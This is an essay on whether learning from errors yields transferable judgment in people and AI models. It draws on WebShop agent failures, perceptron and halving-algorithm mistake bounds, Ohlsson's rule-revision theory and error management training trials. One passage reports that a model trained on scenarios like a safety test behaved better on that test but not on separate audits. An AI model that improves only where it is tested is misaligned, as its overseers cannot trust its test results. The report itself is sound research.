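# Does learning from one's own errors build transferable judgment in people and in AI models?

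## What separates judgment that transfers from avoiding one mistake?

Learning from errors means performing differently later because of having got something wrong. Schools, employers and hospitals rely on people to do this, and developers rely on it when they adjust AI models after failed answers. Psychologists have disagreed about its value. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, recall that B. F. Skinner likened errors to punishment, which can inhibit a behaviour but teaches nothing, and that Albert Bandura wanted guidance to spare learners the harm of making errors. Their own approach treats errors as information about gaps in a learner's knowledge. A correction may help the learner handle new situations better, or it may only stop the learner from repeating that one mistake.

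Judgment that transfers is easy to confuse with avoiding one mistake, as an episode from a simulated online shop shows. The shop, *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), lists 1.18 million real products. An AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools to act as well as write, had to find a high-definition surveillance camera with motion detection for under 50 dollars. It ran a search, received a page of results and typed a second search. WebShop accepts searches only on its search page, as the agent's instructions stated, so the site returned "Invalid action!". The agent then clicked "Back to Search" and the search box reappeared. The error used up one of its twenty allowed steps, and the agent failed the task.

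In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the agent at first reasoned correctly that it should go back from a results page before starting a new search. But the rule it stored for later use was to always go back from a results page, whether or not it was about to start a new search.

Suppose the next customer wants black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather at under 90 dollars. In WebShop, the agent can buy a product only from that product's page, which it can reach only by clicking the product in the search results. With the conditional rule, the agent can open a promising pair, choose the colour and buy, and it goes back only if it needs a different search. An agent that followed the distorted rule literally would alternate between searching and going back until it ran out of steps, and could never buy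 anything. Both rules prevent the original error, so a researcher who counted only "Invalid action!" messages would rate them as equal.

Even the conditional rule transfers narrowly. On a site with a search box on every page, following it only wastes a click. A more general lesson, such as checking which actions a page allows before choosing one, would still help there.

### Errors and feedback

According to the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, there is no universally agreed definition of error, but most people accept that it involves a deviation. A slip deviates from what the person meant to do, and a mistake deviates from a route that would have reached the goal. Here, an error is an action or answer that deviates from the learner's goal or from a standard of correctness, whether or not it does harm.

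A learner's own error is one the learner produced, rather than one the learner only saw or read about. This distinction is not always clear. In *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023), students wrote wrong statements on purpose while studying a text that gave the right ones, then corrected them. The students produced these errors themselves, but not because they had misunderstood anything.

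The feedback a learner gets after an error matters as much as who made the error. Outcome feedback shows only whether an answer was right, while corrective feedback supplies the right answer, with or without the reason. The evaluation records in the study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues include both kinds, although the agents in their main experiment saw neither. One example of outcome feedback is "success=False" with a score of zero. For one failed customer-service task, the record also lists the actions the agent should have taken, including the Houston street address it should have entered. Some feedback falls between the two. One WebShop purchase scored 0.4 out of 1 because the product type and price were right, but only half of the requested attributes and none of the requested options matched. An agent shown that breakdown would know where it went wrong but not what it should have bought.

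### Transfer and judgment

Transfer is better performance on tasks other than those trained on. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) also recognise negative transfer, in which learning in one context worsens performance in another. The always-go-back rule is a clear example. Near transfer is to similar tasks, such as Perkins and Salomon's example of a garage mechanic repairing an engine in a new car model with much the same design as before. Far transfer is to dissimilar tasks, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to investment or politics. In AI research, tasks of a subject or kind absent from the training data are often called out-of-domain.

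Perkins and Salomon warn that near and far transfer have no exact measure. Even the line between transfer and ordinary learning is blurred, because any later test differs from the lesson in some way, if only in the time of day. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci list nine dimensions on which a new task can differ from the old one, and they consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Wong varies the field of knowledge. A student who learns about early smallpox inoculation and applies the idea to COVID-19 vaccines has transferred it to a nearby field, while applying it to lessons that protect people against misinformation is much farther transfer.

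A second distinction is between analogical and adaptive transfer. In analogical transfer, the new task has the same structure as the trained one, so the trained procedure still works. In adaptive transfer, the structure differs, and the learner must change the procedure or devise another. Keith and Frese point out that repeating the training tasks under greater time pressure makes them harder but doesn't change their structure, so success on them is still analogical transfer.

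A task that looks unfamiliar can also have a familiar structure. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs under fixed rules. Psychologists have disguised the same puzzle as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another. People who have worked on one version usually fail to see the connection to the other, though they can use it once somebody points it out. Wong divides successful transfer into recognising that old knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. The puzzle solvers fail at recognition, which shows that a learner can know a useful lesson and still not benefit from it.

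From here on, "judgment" means choosing well in cases that no trained rule settles. The word describes performance and implies nothing about consciousness. Success in adaptive transfer is the closest we have to a direct measure of judgment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it published a new constitution setting out the values and behaviour it wants from them. According to Anthropic, good judgment in novel situations requires a model to generalise from broad principles, because specific rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated.

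Sometimes the goal is only to avoid one particular mistake. Anthropic argues in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules make most sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The danger is mistaking a narrow fix for a general one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on scenarios resembling a safety test reduced its bad behaviour on that test but not on separate audits.

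### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, appends it and repeats. The probability that it answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

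The probability of each step in a model's answer depends on what the model has already written, so one wrong step early on changes the context for all the later steps.

Training has three main steps.

1. **Imitation of text.** In pre-training, the model predicts how existing texts continue, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions miss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.
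2. **Fine-tuning.** Developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually by having it imitate them. The examples might be good answers to users' questions.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model now produces answers itself, each answer earns a reward, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less so. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check.

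All three steps correct errors in a technical sense, since the algorithm keeps reducing the gap between the model's output and some target. The errors at issue here are larger, such as a wrong solution, a failed errand or a harmful action. A negative example is an answer or action that someone has labelled wrong. Developers can penalise it, contrast it with a correct one, or even include it among the texts the model imitates.

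Models, like people, can learn from their own errors or from those of others. On-policy data are training data that the model produces during its training, so any errors in them are its own. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as human experts, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. According to a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, on-policy training improves a model in the situations that its own choices lead it into, while off-policy training can show it behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce on its own. Because a model changes as it learns, a collection of its old errors gradually stops matching the errors it makes now.

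The shopping agent's weights stayed fixed, and its lesson was text that software would give the model in later tasks, so it learned in none of these ways.

### A test on three levels

Researchers can measure how far a lesson transfers by testing learners on three sets of tasks. The first contains the tasks the learner failed, and success on them is called repair. The other two contain held-out tasks, which are used only for testing, and only one of these sets resembles the training tasks. A control group spends the same time with the same information but does not learn through errors. It might study correct solutions instead. The scores in this table are invented and show the percentage of tasks solved.

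| Learners | Failed tasks, tried again | Similar new tasks | Dissimilar new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Control group | 45 | 55 | 32 |
| Narrow avoidance | 85 | 56 | 31 |
| Near transfer only | 80 | 70 | 32 |
| General learning | 75 | 70 | 45 |

Narrow avoidance has the highest repair score in the table. It scores 40 points above the control group on the failed tasks but practically the same on new ones. General learning repairs somewhat less but gains 15 points on similar tasks and 13 on dissimilar ones. Only the gain on dissimilar tasks could be evidence of judgment, and only if those tasks differ in structure and not just in appearance. Transfer is negative if learners score lower on new tasks than untrained learners do, and a shopper that always goes back would score close to zero on them.

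The untrained learners solve a tenth of the tasks they had failed because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by selecting tasks that a model had failed in three separate attempts. Including untrained learners also helps show how much the control group's own training helped. None of the 24 studies that Keith and Frese reviewed included an untrained group, so their figures compare one kind of training with another but don't measure how much either improves on no training.

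The timing of the test also matters. Keith and Frese cite a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three movement tasks. Those who practised the movements in separate blocks did better during training than those who practised them in random order, but worse on a new task afterwards. Scores from the training period can therefore favour the method that transfers less well. For models, the equivalent of testing after training is to freeze the weights and any stored notes before the test begins.

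Four other differences tend to accompany errors, and each could produce a gain that is then attributed to the errors. One is difficulty. Errors are most common on hard tasks, so people or models that learn from them have often practised on harder material. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared learning from failure with learning from success, the failures came from tasks that the model had failed three times and the successes from tasks that it had solved three times, so the two conditions differed in difficulty as well as outcome.

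In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, while the trainer tells them to expect errors and encourages them to learn from their mistakes. The usual comparison group follows step-by-step instructions, which remove both the errors and the exploration. If the first group does better, the exploration may be the reason. Keith and Frese therefore also looked at comparisons with learners who explored but weren't encouraged to make errors.

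Someone who errs also often receives a correction that someone who answers correctly may not, and that correction could have been just as useful without the error. The effects of the error and the correction are especially hard to separate in AI agents, because corrective feedback can contain much of the solution, as the Houston address did.

Finally, learning from errors can mean longer practice, because making, noticing and correcting an error all take time. Wong controlled for this by fixing the study time and having every student write and correct false statements for one text and write accurate restatements for another. But when time is fixed, correcting errors leaves less of it for further material. If researchers equalise the material instead, they have to give the learners who make errors more time. With models, researchers face the same choice between equalising the number of training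 examples and equalising the amount of computing.

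## How much can an error teach beyond itself?

Corrective feedback usually carries more information than outcome feedback, and the difference is measurable in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a question has k equally likely answers and a learner picks a wrong one. Saying "that one is wrong" leaves k − 1 possible answers, so it provides log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits. Giving the right answer leaves only one, so it provides log₂ k bits.

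| Possible answers (k) | "That one is wrong" | The right answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.415 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.152 bits | 3.32 bits |

When a question has two possible answers, learning that one is wrong is as informative as learning which is right, because ruling out one establishes the other. With ten possible answers, learning the right one provides about 22 times as much information as learning that one is wrong. A learner can make up the difference through repeated errors. On a question with four possible answers, three different wrong guesses provide 0.415, 0.585 and 1 bit, which add up to the 2 bits the right answer provides.

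Experiments do not consistently support the claim that people learn more from hearing that they were right than from hearing that they were wrong, as Ohlsson (2003) points out in *Feedback and Transfer in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*. The claim rests on what Ohlsson calls the argument from information content, in which a learner who guesses correctly among k possible answers and hears "right" gains log₂ k bits. This calculation assumes that the learner has no favourite answer. If the learner gives its own answer a probability p, hearing "wrong" supplies log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. At 90% confidence that is 3.32 bits, as much as somebody with no idea would gain from hearing which of ten answers is right. The confident learner now knows that a firm belief was false, but not necessarily what should replace it.

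All of these bits concern a single question. An error can teach something about other questions only if the learner uses it to choose between rules that also cover those questions.

### Finding a rule by elimination

Errors alone can be enough to find a general rule. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes the halving algorithm. A learner might start with 1,024 candidate rules, each of which answers yes or no to every possible case, and one of which is always right. For each new case, the learner gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give. If that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner deletes them. One mistake leaves at most 512 candidates, two leave at most 256, and ten leave only the correct rule. The learner cannot make an eleventh mistake, even on a case unlike any it has seen. For N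 candidates the limit is log₂ N mistakes, and Littlestone shows that it holds even if the learner deletes rules only after mistakes.

In this setting, a learner learns at least as much from an error as from a success, contrary to the argument from information content. A wrong majority answer eliminates at least half of the candidate rules, while a right one eliminates at most half, and none if all the rules agreed. Sometimes one error is enough to identify the correct rule. If a learner knows that exactly one of a million codes opens a lock, it can predict "no" for each code in turn. Its only mistake will be on the code that works, and it will then know the answer for all million.

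The limit on mistakes does not determine when they will happen. Littlestone notes that the same case could come up any number of times before the learner meets one it can't yet handle. A long run without errors may therefore show only that the cases were alike.

The correct rule must also be among the candidates. If even the best of the N candidates errs r times, the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee grows roughly as log₂ N + r, according to Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*. They also find that when there are k possible answers instead of two, a learner who is told only "right" or "wrong" makes, in the worst case, about k times as many mistakes as one who is always told the correct answer.

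### What the learner can represent

Few learners could list every rule they might adopt. The perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, keeps a single rule and changes it only after a mistake. Each case is a list of numbers, x, with a correct label, y, of +1 or −1. The perceptron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. After a mistake, it adds y times x to its list of weights, which moves the total for that case towards the right answer. Because every case uses the same weights, the correction also affects cases it has not seen.

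Geometrically, the weights define a flat boundary between the two classes. Let R be the greatest distance of any case from the origin, the point where all the numbers are zero. Suppose some flat boundary through the origin puts every case on its correct side, and let γ, the margin, be the distance from that boundary to the nearest case. Albert Novikoff's 1962 theorem shows that the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, in the notation of *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026).

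*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof, which starts with all the weights in w at zero. Let u be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the good boundary, pointing to the +1 side. Each correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of u, so after M mistakes w has moved at least Mγ that way. The perceptron corrects w only when w gave the wrong answer, and such a correction can increase the squared length of w by at most R². After M mistakes, w is therefore no longer than R√M. Since w can't reach further in any direction than its own length, Mγ ≤ R√M, and so M ≤ (R/γ)².

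With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes. At that point w has moved at least 10 in the direction of u and its length is at most 10, so another mistake is impossible. The limit is the same for a thousand cases or a billion. A perceptron given a billion different cases must therefore classify all but at most 100 of them correctly the first time.

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, states that a finite number of corrections will teach a perceptron to tell apart any two categories that a flat boundary can separate. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. No flat boundary separates "on" from "off", so a perceptron that receives only the two switch positions will keep making mistakes however often somebody corrects it. With the same lamp and the same corrections, a perceptron that instead receives one number, +1 when the switches match and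 −1 when they differ, learns the rule from a single mistake.

A learner that can represent anything has the opposite problem. Suppose it stores every corrected case in a table, and each case consists of 20 yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. Any pattern of answers could fill the table, so correcting one case teaches the learner nothing about the others. It never repeats a mistake, but it can only guess on new cases, and at worst it gets all of them wrong.

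Now suppose a learner assumes that a single feature decides the answer. It has 20 candidate rules, and since log₂ 20 is 4.32, the halving algorithm makes at most four mistakes. But if the answer depends on two features, the correct rule isn't among the candidates, and corrections may eventually eliminate all 20. Whether a correction fixes only one case or teaches a general principle depends on which rules the learner can represent and which it excludes in advance.

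### Adding a condition to a faulty rule

In 1996, the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson published a theory of how people might correct a partly learned skill. He describes a skill as a set of rules, each pairing an action with the conditions for performing it. Errors arise when the conditions are too general, so the learner performs the action in the wrong situations. The agent's always-go-back rule in WebShop is too general because it lacks the condition that the agent's goal is to start a new search.

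Ohlsson and Rees (1992), in *A Model of Knowledge-Based Skill Acquisition*, had already built the mechanism into a computer program. The program stores its background knowledge as constraints, each specifying when it applies and what must then be true. For example, if a vehicle is moving along Fifth Avenue, it should be going east. After each step, the program checks the new situation against its constraints and treats any violation, such as a car going west, as an error. It attributes the error to the last rule it used, because that rule produced the situation. It then replaces the rule with two narrower versions, one that applies only where the constraint is irrelevant and one that applies only where the action is certain to satisfy it. A rule may need several such revisions before it stops causing errors.

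Subtraction shows how this could work. Ohlsson (2015), in *Constraint-Based Modeling*, describes schoolchildren who subtract 65 from 324 and get 341. They take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so they get 5 − 4 = 1 in the units and 6 − 2 = 4 in the tens, then copy down the 3.

Suppose a child follows the rule "if a column contains two digits, write the difference between them", but also knows that the bottom digit must be subtracted from the top one. In the units column, the child has followed the rule and taken 4 from 5 instead of 5 from 4. The child sees that this is wrong, traces the error to the rule, and adds the condition that the top digit must be at least as large as the bottom one. The rule no longer applies to 4 over 5, so the child can use a rule for borrowing instead. The child then works out 14 − 5 = 9 and 11 − 6 = 5, has 2 left in the hundreds,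 and writes 259.

The new condition compares the two digits, so it works for columns the child has never seen. A child who learned only to avoid subtracting when 4 is over 5 would also get this column right, but would still get 3 over 5 wrong.

Adding a condition prevents the wrong action without supplying the right one, so the child must already know how to borrow or must learn it some other way. According to *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, most arithmetic errors are small deviations from standard procedures that arise through overgeneralisation or omission. Ohlsson's mechanism suits overgeneralisation better than omission, because a child who leaves out a step needs an extra action. For example, some children borrow but forget to reduce the digit they borrowed from, so they get 369 for 324 − 65. A rule can also be too narrow and fail to apply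 when it should. Pazzani's method in *Detecting and Correcting Errors of Omission After Explanation-Based Learning* finds and revises the rule responsible.

Ohlsson and Rees predict little transfer between domains because their theory places general knowledge in the constraints, not in the skill itself. Their program could transfer its counting skill to other counting tasks, but a corrected subtraction rule would not help it with chemistry. The program learned to count, subtract and work out molecular structures, which shows that the mechanism can work, but Ohlsson and Rees made no strong claim that people learn this way.

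### Blaming the right step

The subtraction example worked because the child noticed the error in the column where it happened. Suppose instead that the child finishes the subtraction and notices only that the answer, 341, is impossible because it is larger than the starting number, 324. The last step was to copy down the 3, so a child who followed the rule of blaming the last step would blame one that followed the standard procedure.

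The child might then decide to copy down a hundreds digit only if the digits already written form a smaller number than the ones above them. This rule would prevent the answer 341, because 41 is larger than 24. But it would also stop a child who borrows correctly from writing the 2 in the right answer, 259, because 59 is larger than 24 too.

A check on the final answer can also miss the error. For 361 − 128, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 247 instead of 233. Since 247 is less than 361, the child has no reason to suspect a mistake. In Ohlsson's theory, background knowledge limits both which errors a learner can detect and what the learner can conclude from them.

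The longer a task is, the harder it is to find the step that caused an error. If a solution has 16 steps and exactly one is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one, finding it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Knowing only that the final result was wrong provides none of this information, because all 16 steps remain equally suspect. A learner who can check intermediate results can find the fault in four checks, starting after step 8, then after step 4 or 12, and halving the remaining steps each time. Without such checks, the learner has to guess or rely on other knowledge. AI agents that write lessons from failed tasks face the same difficulty.

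In *Learning from Failures for Cognitive Flexibility*, Choi and Ohlsson (2010) call the earlier method of assigning blame for errors simplistic. In their newer program, general skills use more specific ones, so an error could lie at any level. The program adds the new condition at the highest level where it can identify every object the condition refers to.

In one example, the program puts a red block on a blue one, which violates a constraint that stacked blocks must match in colour. It then requires matching colours whenever it stacks blocks, so the lesson covers blocks and colours not involved in the error. When a concept has several definitions, the program revises its skill for all of them, including any that it has not yet encountered. Not all of its revisions are useful, however, and one was so narrow that it could never apply.

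### Near misses

Another way to locate a fault is to compare a failure with a success. Choi and Ohlsson object that the two situations may differ in many features, most of them irrelevant to the outcome. If they differ in d features, any of 2ᵈ − 1 combinations of those features could be responsible, so there is one possible explanation when d is 1 but 31 when d is 5.

The computer scientist Patrick Winston used this in his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. He called a negative example a near miss if it differed from a positive one in just one important respect. In *Lecture 15*, he explains the idea to students with an arch made of two upright blocks and a third lying across the top. If the teacher takes the top block down and says that the result is not an arch, the learner can conclude that the uprights must support the top block. If the teacher instead pushes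 the uprights together until they touch and says the same, the learner can conclude that there must be a gap between them.

Winston's result depends largely on the teacher's choice of examples. Murdock (1997), in *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, summarises it as showing that a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples is enough for effective learning. A learner's own errors are not selected in this way and often differ from the nearest success in several features.

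Even a near miss that differs from a success in only one detail can be explained in several ways. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 78 − 25 right, with 53, but answers 51 instead of 49 for 74 − 25. The two problems differ only in the top units digit, so that digit must matter. The child could still conclude that the method fails when the top digit is 4, when it is below 5, or when it is smaller than the digit beneath it. An error on 73 − 25 would rule out only the first explanation. An error on 76 − 28, where 6 stands over 8, would rule out the second.

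## Do people who make errors in training perform better on new tasks?

A person who gets a subtraction problem wrong could use the error to eliminate some faulty rules, but may not do so. Studies of error management training test what adults learn from their errors, usually by teaching them to use a computer program and then giving them new tasks to attempt without help.

### Training with and without errors

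In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* (2005), Keith and Frese taught 55 university students to make slides in PowerPoint. Every student first read a two-page manual on the menus, the toolbars and the undo function, and practised on a simple slide. They then had 30 minutes to copy two printed slides, one with shapes and text boxes and the other with a table.

Eighteen students, the error-avoidant group, received written instructions for every step. The experimenter told them that this was the quickest way to learn the most important functions. The other 37 had to work out the slides for themselves. Their poster read "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The experimenter repeated this and similar statements, but helped only if a student could not continue, for example after losing a toolbar. While working on the second slide, 20 of the 37 also had a list of questions to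 ask themselves, such as what they were trying to achieve and what they already knew about the program that might help.

All the students thought aloud as they worked. Those without instructions remarked that something had gone wrong about 21 times on average, compared with about 9 times in the error-avoidant group, so the instructions reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

In the test, everyone had 36 minutes to copy three harder slides without the manual. Some parts measured analogical transfer and needed only what the students had already practised, such as inserting a four-by-four table after a three-by-three one. Other parts measured adaptive transfer and needed functions the students had never used, such as making a bar chart. The groups did about equally well on the familiar parts, but the students who had trained with errors did 0.75 standard deviations better on the unfamiliar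 ones.

That figure is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.75 means that the average student who trained with errors outscored about 77% of those who trained without them. The difference was statistically significant only after Keith and Frese adjusted for computer experience, because the error-avoidant group happened to know more of the relevant functions before training.

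*Integrating Errors into the Training Process* (Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, 2003) describes a harsher training experiment from 1991, in which trainees spent their fifth and sixth hours on tasks that nobody had completed in a trial run. One task was to type the Danish word "Øre" in WordStar, a 1980s word processor. The trainees knew that a solution existed, and the trainers gave them slogans such as "I have made an error. Great!" to make the frustration bearable.

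### The average effect

In their 2008 meta-analysis, Keith and Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. A positive d favours error management training.

| Studies included | Number of studies | Participants | d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 24 | 2,183 | 0.44 |
| Scores during training | 4 | 505 | −0.15 |
| Scores after training | 20 | 1,678 | 0.56 |
| Analogical transfer | 13 | 1,647 | 0.20 |
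| Adaptive transfer | 11 | 536 | 0.80 |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 1,257 | 0.58 |
| Compared with exploration alone | 13 | 1,158 | 0.19 |

The advantage was four times as large on tasks that required a new solution as on tasks that resembled the training, as we would expect if errors taught people something more general than how to avoid those errors. All but one of the studies assigned people to groups at random. Eleven were unpublished, so the average is less likely to reflect only published successes.

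The figure of 0.80 needs some care because Keith and Frese counted only the hardest tasks when a study used several levels of difficulty, since their theory treats those as the most relevant. They also examined each feature of the studies separately, so the table doesn't give the effect on adaptive transfer when the comparison group also explored. The average advantage over exploration alone was only 0.19 across all kinds of task, so much of the benefit may come from working without instructions.

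Not every study favoured errors. In a study of database searching by Debowski, Wood and Bandura, guided learners did better by 0.73 standard deviations. A search always returns some records, and beginners can't easily tell whether a different search would have found better ones, so they may not notice the errors they are meant to learn from. On average, error management training had an effect of 0.56 on tasks with clear feedback and 0.19 on tasks without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unclear feedback alone can't explain the result, because another study of database searching found an advantage of 0.69 for error management over exploration without encouragement.

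These studies tested adaptive transfer on tasks close to the training, not far transfer. For example, a student who had never made a chart had to work out how to make one, but in the same program and usually within hours of the training. Of the 24 studies, 18 taught software, three taught database searching and three used a computer simulation of decision-making. None measured job performance afterwards.

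### Why scores during training mislead

Learners who follow good instructions can finish a task without understanding it, so their training scores partly reflect the quality of the instructions. Learners who explore lose time on wrong solutions. In the test, neither group has instructions, and their ranking can reverse. In an experiment with 110 students in Keith's doctoral dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, the error-avoidant group did better during training, but the error management group did better on novel tasks afterwards.

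This reversal may have occurred because the test resembled only the explorers' training, in which they had practised solving problems alone. Keith and Frese regard this resemblance as an advantage of the method, because people at work also meet unexpected problems with no trainer beside them. But the other group might have caught up if it had practised without instructions for a while, whether or not it made many errors.

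The evidence on who benefits most is also inconsistent. In the dissertation, cognitive ability predicted success on novel tasks only in the error-avoidant group, which suggests that training with errors made ability matter less. But a 2002 study by Gully and others, which Heimbeck and colleagues discuss, found that the people who gained from error training were those of high ability.

### Making errors and being encouraged to make them

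Heimbeck and colleagues separated the effect of making errors from the effect of encouragement. They taught Excel to 87 students in three equal groups. Two groups explored, but only one was told that errors were useful. The third followed instructions, and the experimenter corrected any error immediately without explaining it. Each group trained for 45 minutes, took a test straight afterwards and a harder one about a week later.

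The encouraged group did best on both tests. On the most difficult tasks a week later, it averaged 3.48 points, compared with 2.10 for the group that explored without encouragement and 1.62 for the group that followed instructions. The last two groups did not differ significantly, so errors alone brought no reliable benefit. But with only 29 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, and the unencouraged explorers averaged slightly more than the instructed group on all four measures.

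Keith and Frese proposed that encouraging slogans help people control their frustration, and that working through errors gives them practice in planning, monitoring and evaluating what they do, which psychologists call metacognition. In the PowerPoint experiment, they measured emotion control with a questionnaire that included the statement "I calmly considered how I could continue the task". They measured metacognition by the share of students' spoken remarks that showed planning, monitoring or evaluation.

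Both measures were higher in the error management groups, and both predicted adaptive transfer. Once Keith and Frese took the two into account, the type of training no longer predicted the scores. This is what we would expect if the training works through emotion control and metacognition, but it doesn't prove that it does. Students filled in the questionnaire after the test, so those who had done badly may have remembered being less calm. The recordings avoid that problem because they were made during training, and the raters did not know which group each student was in.

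A more direct test is to increase metacognition and see whether transfer improves. The 20 students with the list of questions asked themselves more questions of that kind, but did not do significantly better on unfamiliar tasks than the students who had only the slogans. Keith and Frese suggest that the instructions may have been too weak or the practice too short.

### Reading head scans

Neither of these experiments had everyone explore while varying how many errors they made. Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*. They randomly assigned 212 emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) from seven US programmes to three versions of a one-hour online course on recognising bleeding and raised pressure inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans.

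All three versions used the same nine teaching cases and written explanations. In two versions, residents examined a scan and answered questions before they saw the explanation, the same order used in productive failure. The questions were difficult in one version (such as what type of bleed was present and where) and easy in the other (such as whether there was any bleed). In the third version, residents saw the explanation first and had no questions to answer.

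The test began as soon as the course ended and included 18 new scans. Some closely resembled the teaching cases, while others required residents to apply what they had learned to cases that looked different. The 150 residents who completed it had these average scores:

| Version of the course | Errors in training | Familiar cases | Novel cases | Completed the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Difficult questions first | 51.4% | 75.1% | 60.6% | 45 of 70 |
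| Easy questions first | 15.8% | 73.6% | 45.2% | 48 of 71 |
| Explanation first | No questions | 74.4% | 40.9% | 57 of 71 |

The three groups scored nearly the same on familiar cases. On novel cases, residents who had been given difficult questions scored 15.4 percentage points higher than those given easy ones, and 19.7 points higher than those who had read the explanation first. The easy-question group also examined each scan before reading about it but made few errors. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of the explanation-first group, so attempting a case before reading the explanation was not enough to produce the gain.

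Aliaga and colleagues attribute the gain to errors. In a statistical analysis of the two groups that answered questions, the number of errors accounted for 87.2% of the effect of difficult questions on performance with novel cases. But the researchers influenced the number of errors only indirectly, by changing the questions. A resident who has to name and locate a bleed practises finer distinctions than one who only has to detect it, even if every answer is right. To isolate the effect of errors, researchers would have to ask everyone the same questions and make some residents err less, perhaps by giving them hints.

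One result fits the idea that the errors themselves helped. In the difficult-question group, first-year residents made the most errors and then scored highest on novel cases, whereas in the other two groups the more senior residents did better. If errors were only a sign of knowing less, the first-years should have scored lowest. Aliaga and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that beginners may find it easier to accept and learn from their mistakes, or that the questions were too easy to challenge senior residents. However, Keith and Frese describe an earlier driving-simulator study in which drivers who made more errors in training did worse on a transfer task, although they tended not to repeat the same errors.

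Dropout also complicates the comparison with the explanation-first group. About 80% of that group completed the test, against 64% of the difficult-question group and 68% of the easy-question group. If the less motivated residents dropped out, those who remained in the question groups may have been unusually keen. This could exaggerate the 19.7-point difference, but it explains little of the difference between the two question groups, since their completion rates were similar. Nobody supervised the test, but if residents shared answers, that probably made the groups' scores more alike. Because residents took the test immediately, the trial does not show whether the advantage would last a week or carry over to patient care.

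Aliaga and colleagues mention a study of veterinary students learning to read blood smears that found no difference between error management and error avoidance training. All the students received instruction before they practised, and all could make errors and learn whether they were right, so the two kinds of training were less distinct.

### Changing only the message

Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills*, gave 430 first-year students of medicine, dentistry, physiotherapy and midwifery the same resuscitation training but varied what they were told about errors. Every student watched a tutor demonstrate the procedure and then practised chest compressions on a manikin that clicked at the correct depth. Before practising, one group saw a video and posters that described errors as an important part of learning.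 A second group saw a video and posters about avoiding errors, and a third received neither message.

A week later, without the click, 63.8% of the first group compressed the chest to the correct average depth, compared with 40.5% of the students told to avoid errors and 40.4% of those told nothing about errors. Before the training, the figures were 46.4%, 27.2% and 34.5%, so the first two groups were already 19.2 points apart. That gap grew by only 4.1 points, to 23.3.

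The trial tested whether the messages led to equivalent performance, and Schmidt and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference of less than 19 points as equivalent. For depth, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups ran from 11.4 to 34.2 points. That interval extends too far past 19 to establish equivalence, although Schmidt and colleagues call the result equivalence with a trend towards superiority. For compression speed, the groups did meet the equivalence standard, with 42.8%, 45.8% and 47.1% at the correct rate. Those figures had hardly changed since before the training, so they are weak evidence of how well each group learned.

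The students took the same test before and after, on the skill they had practised, so the trial provides no evidence about transfer. It does give some reassurance to teachers who fear that welcoming errors will make students worse at a basic procedure.

### When it is better to prevent errors

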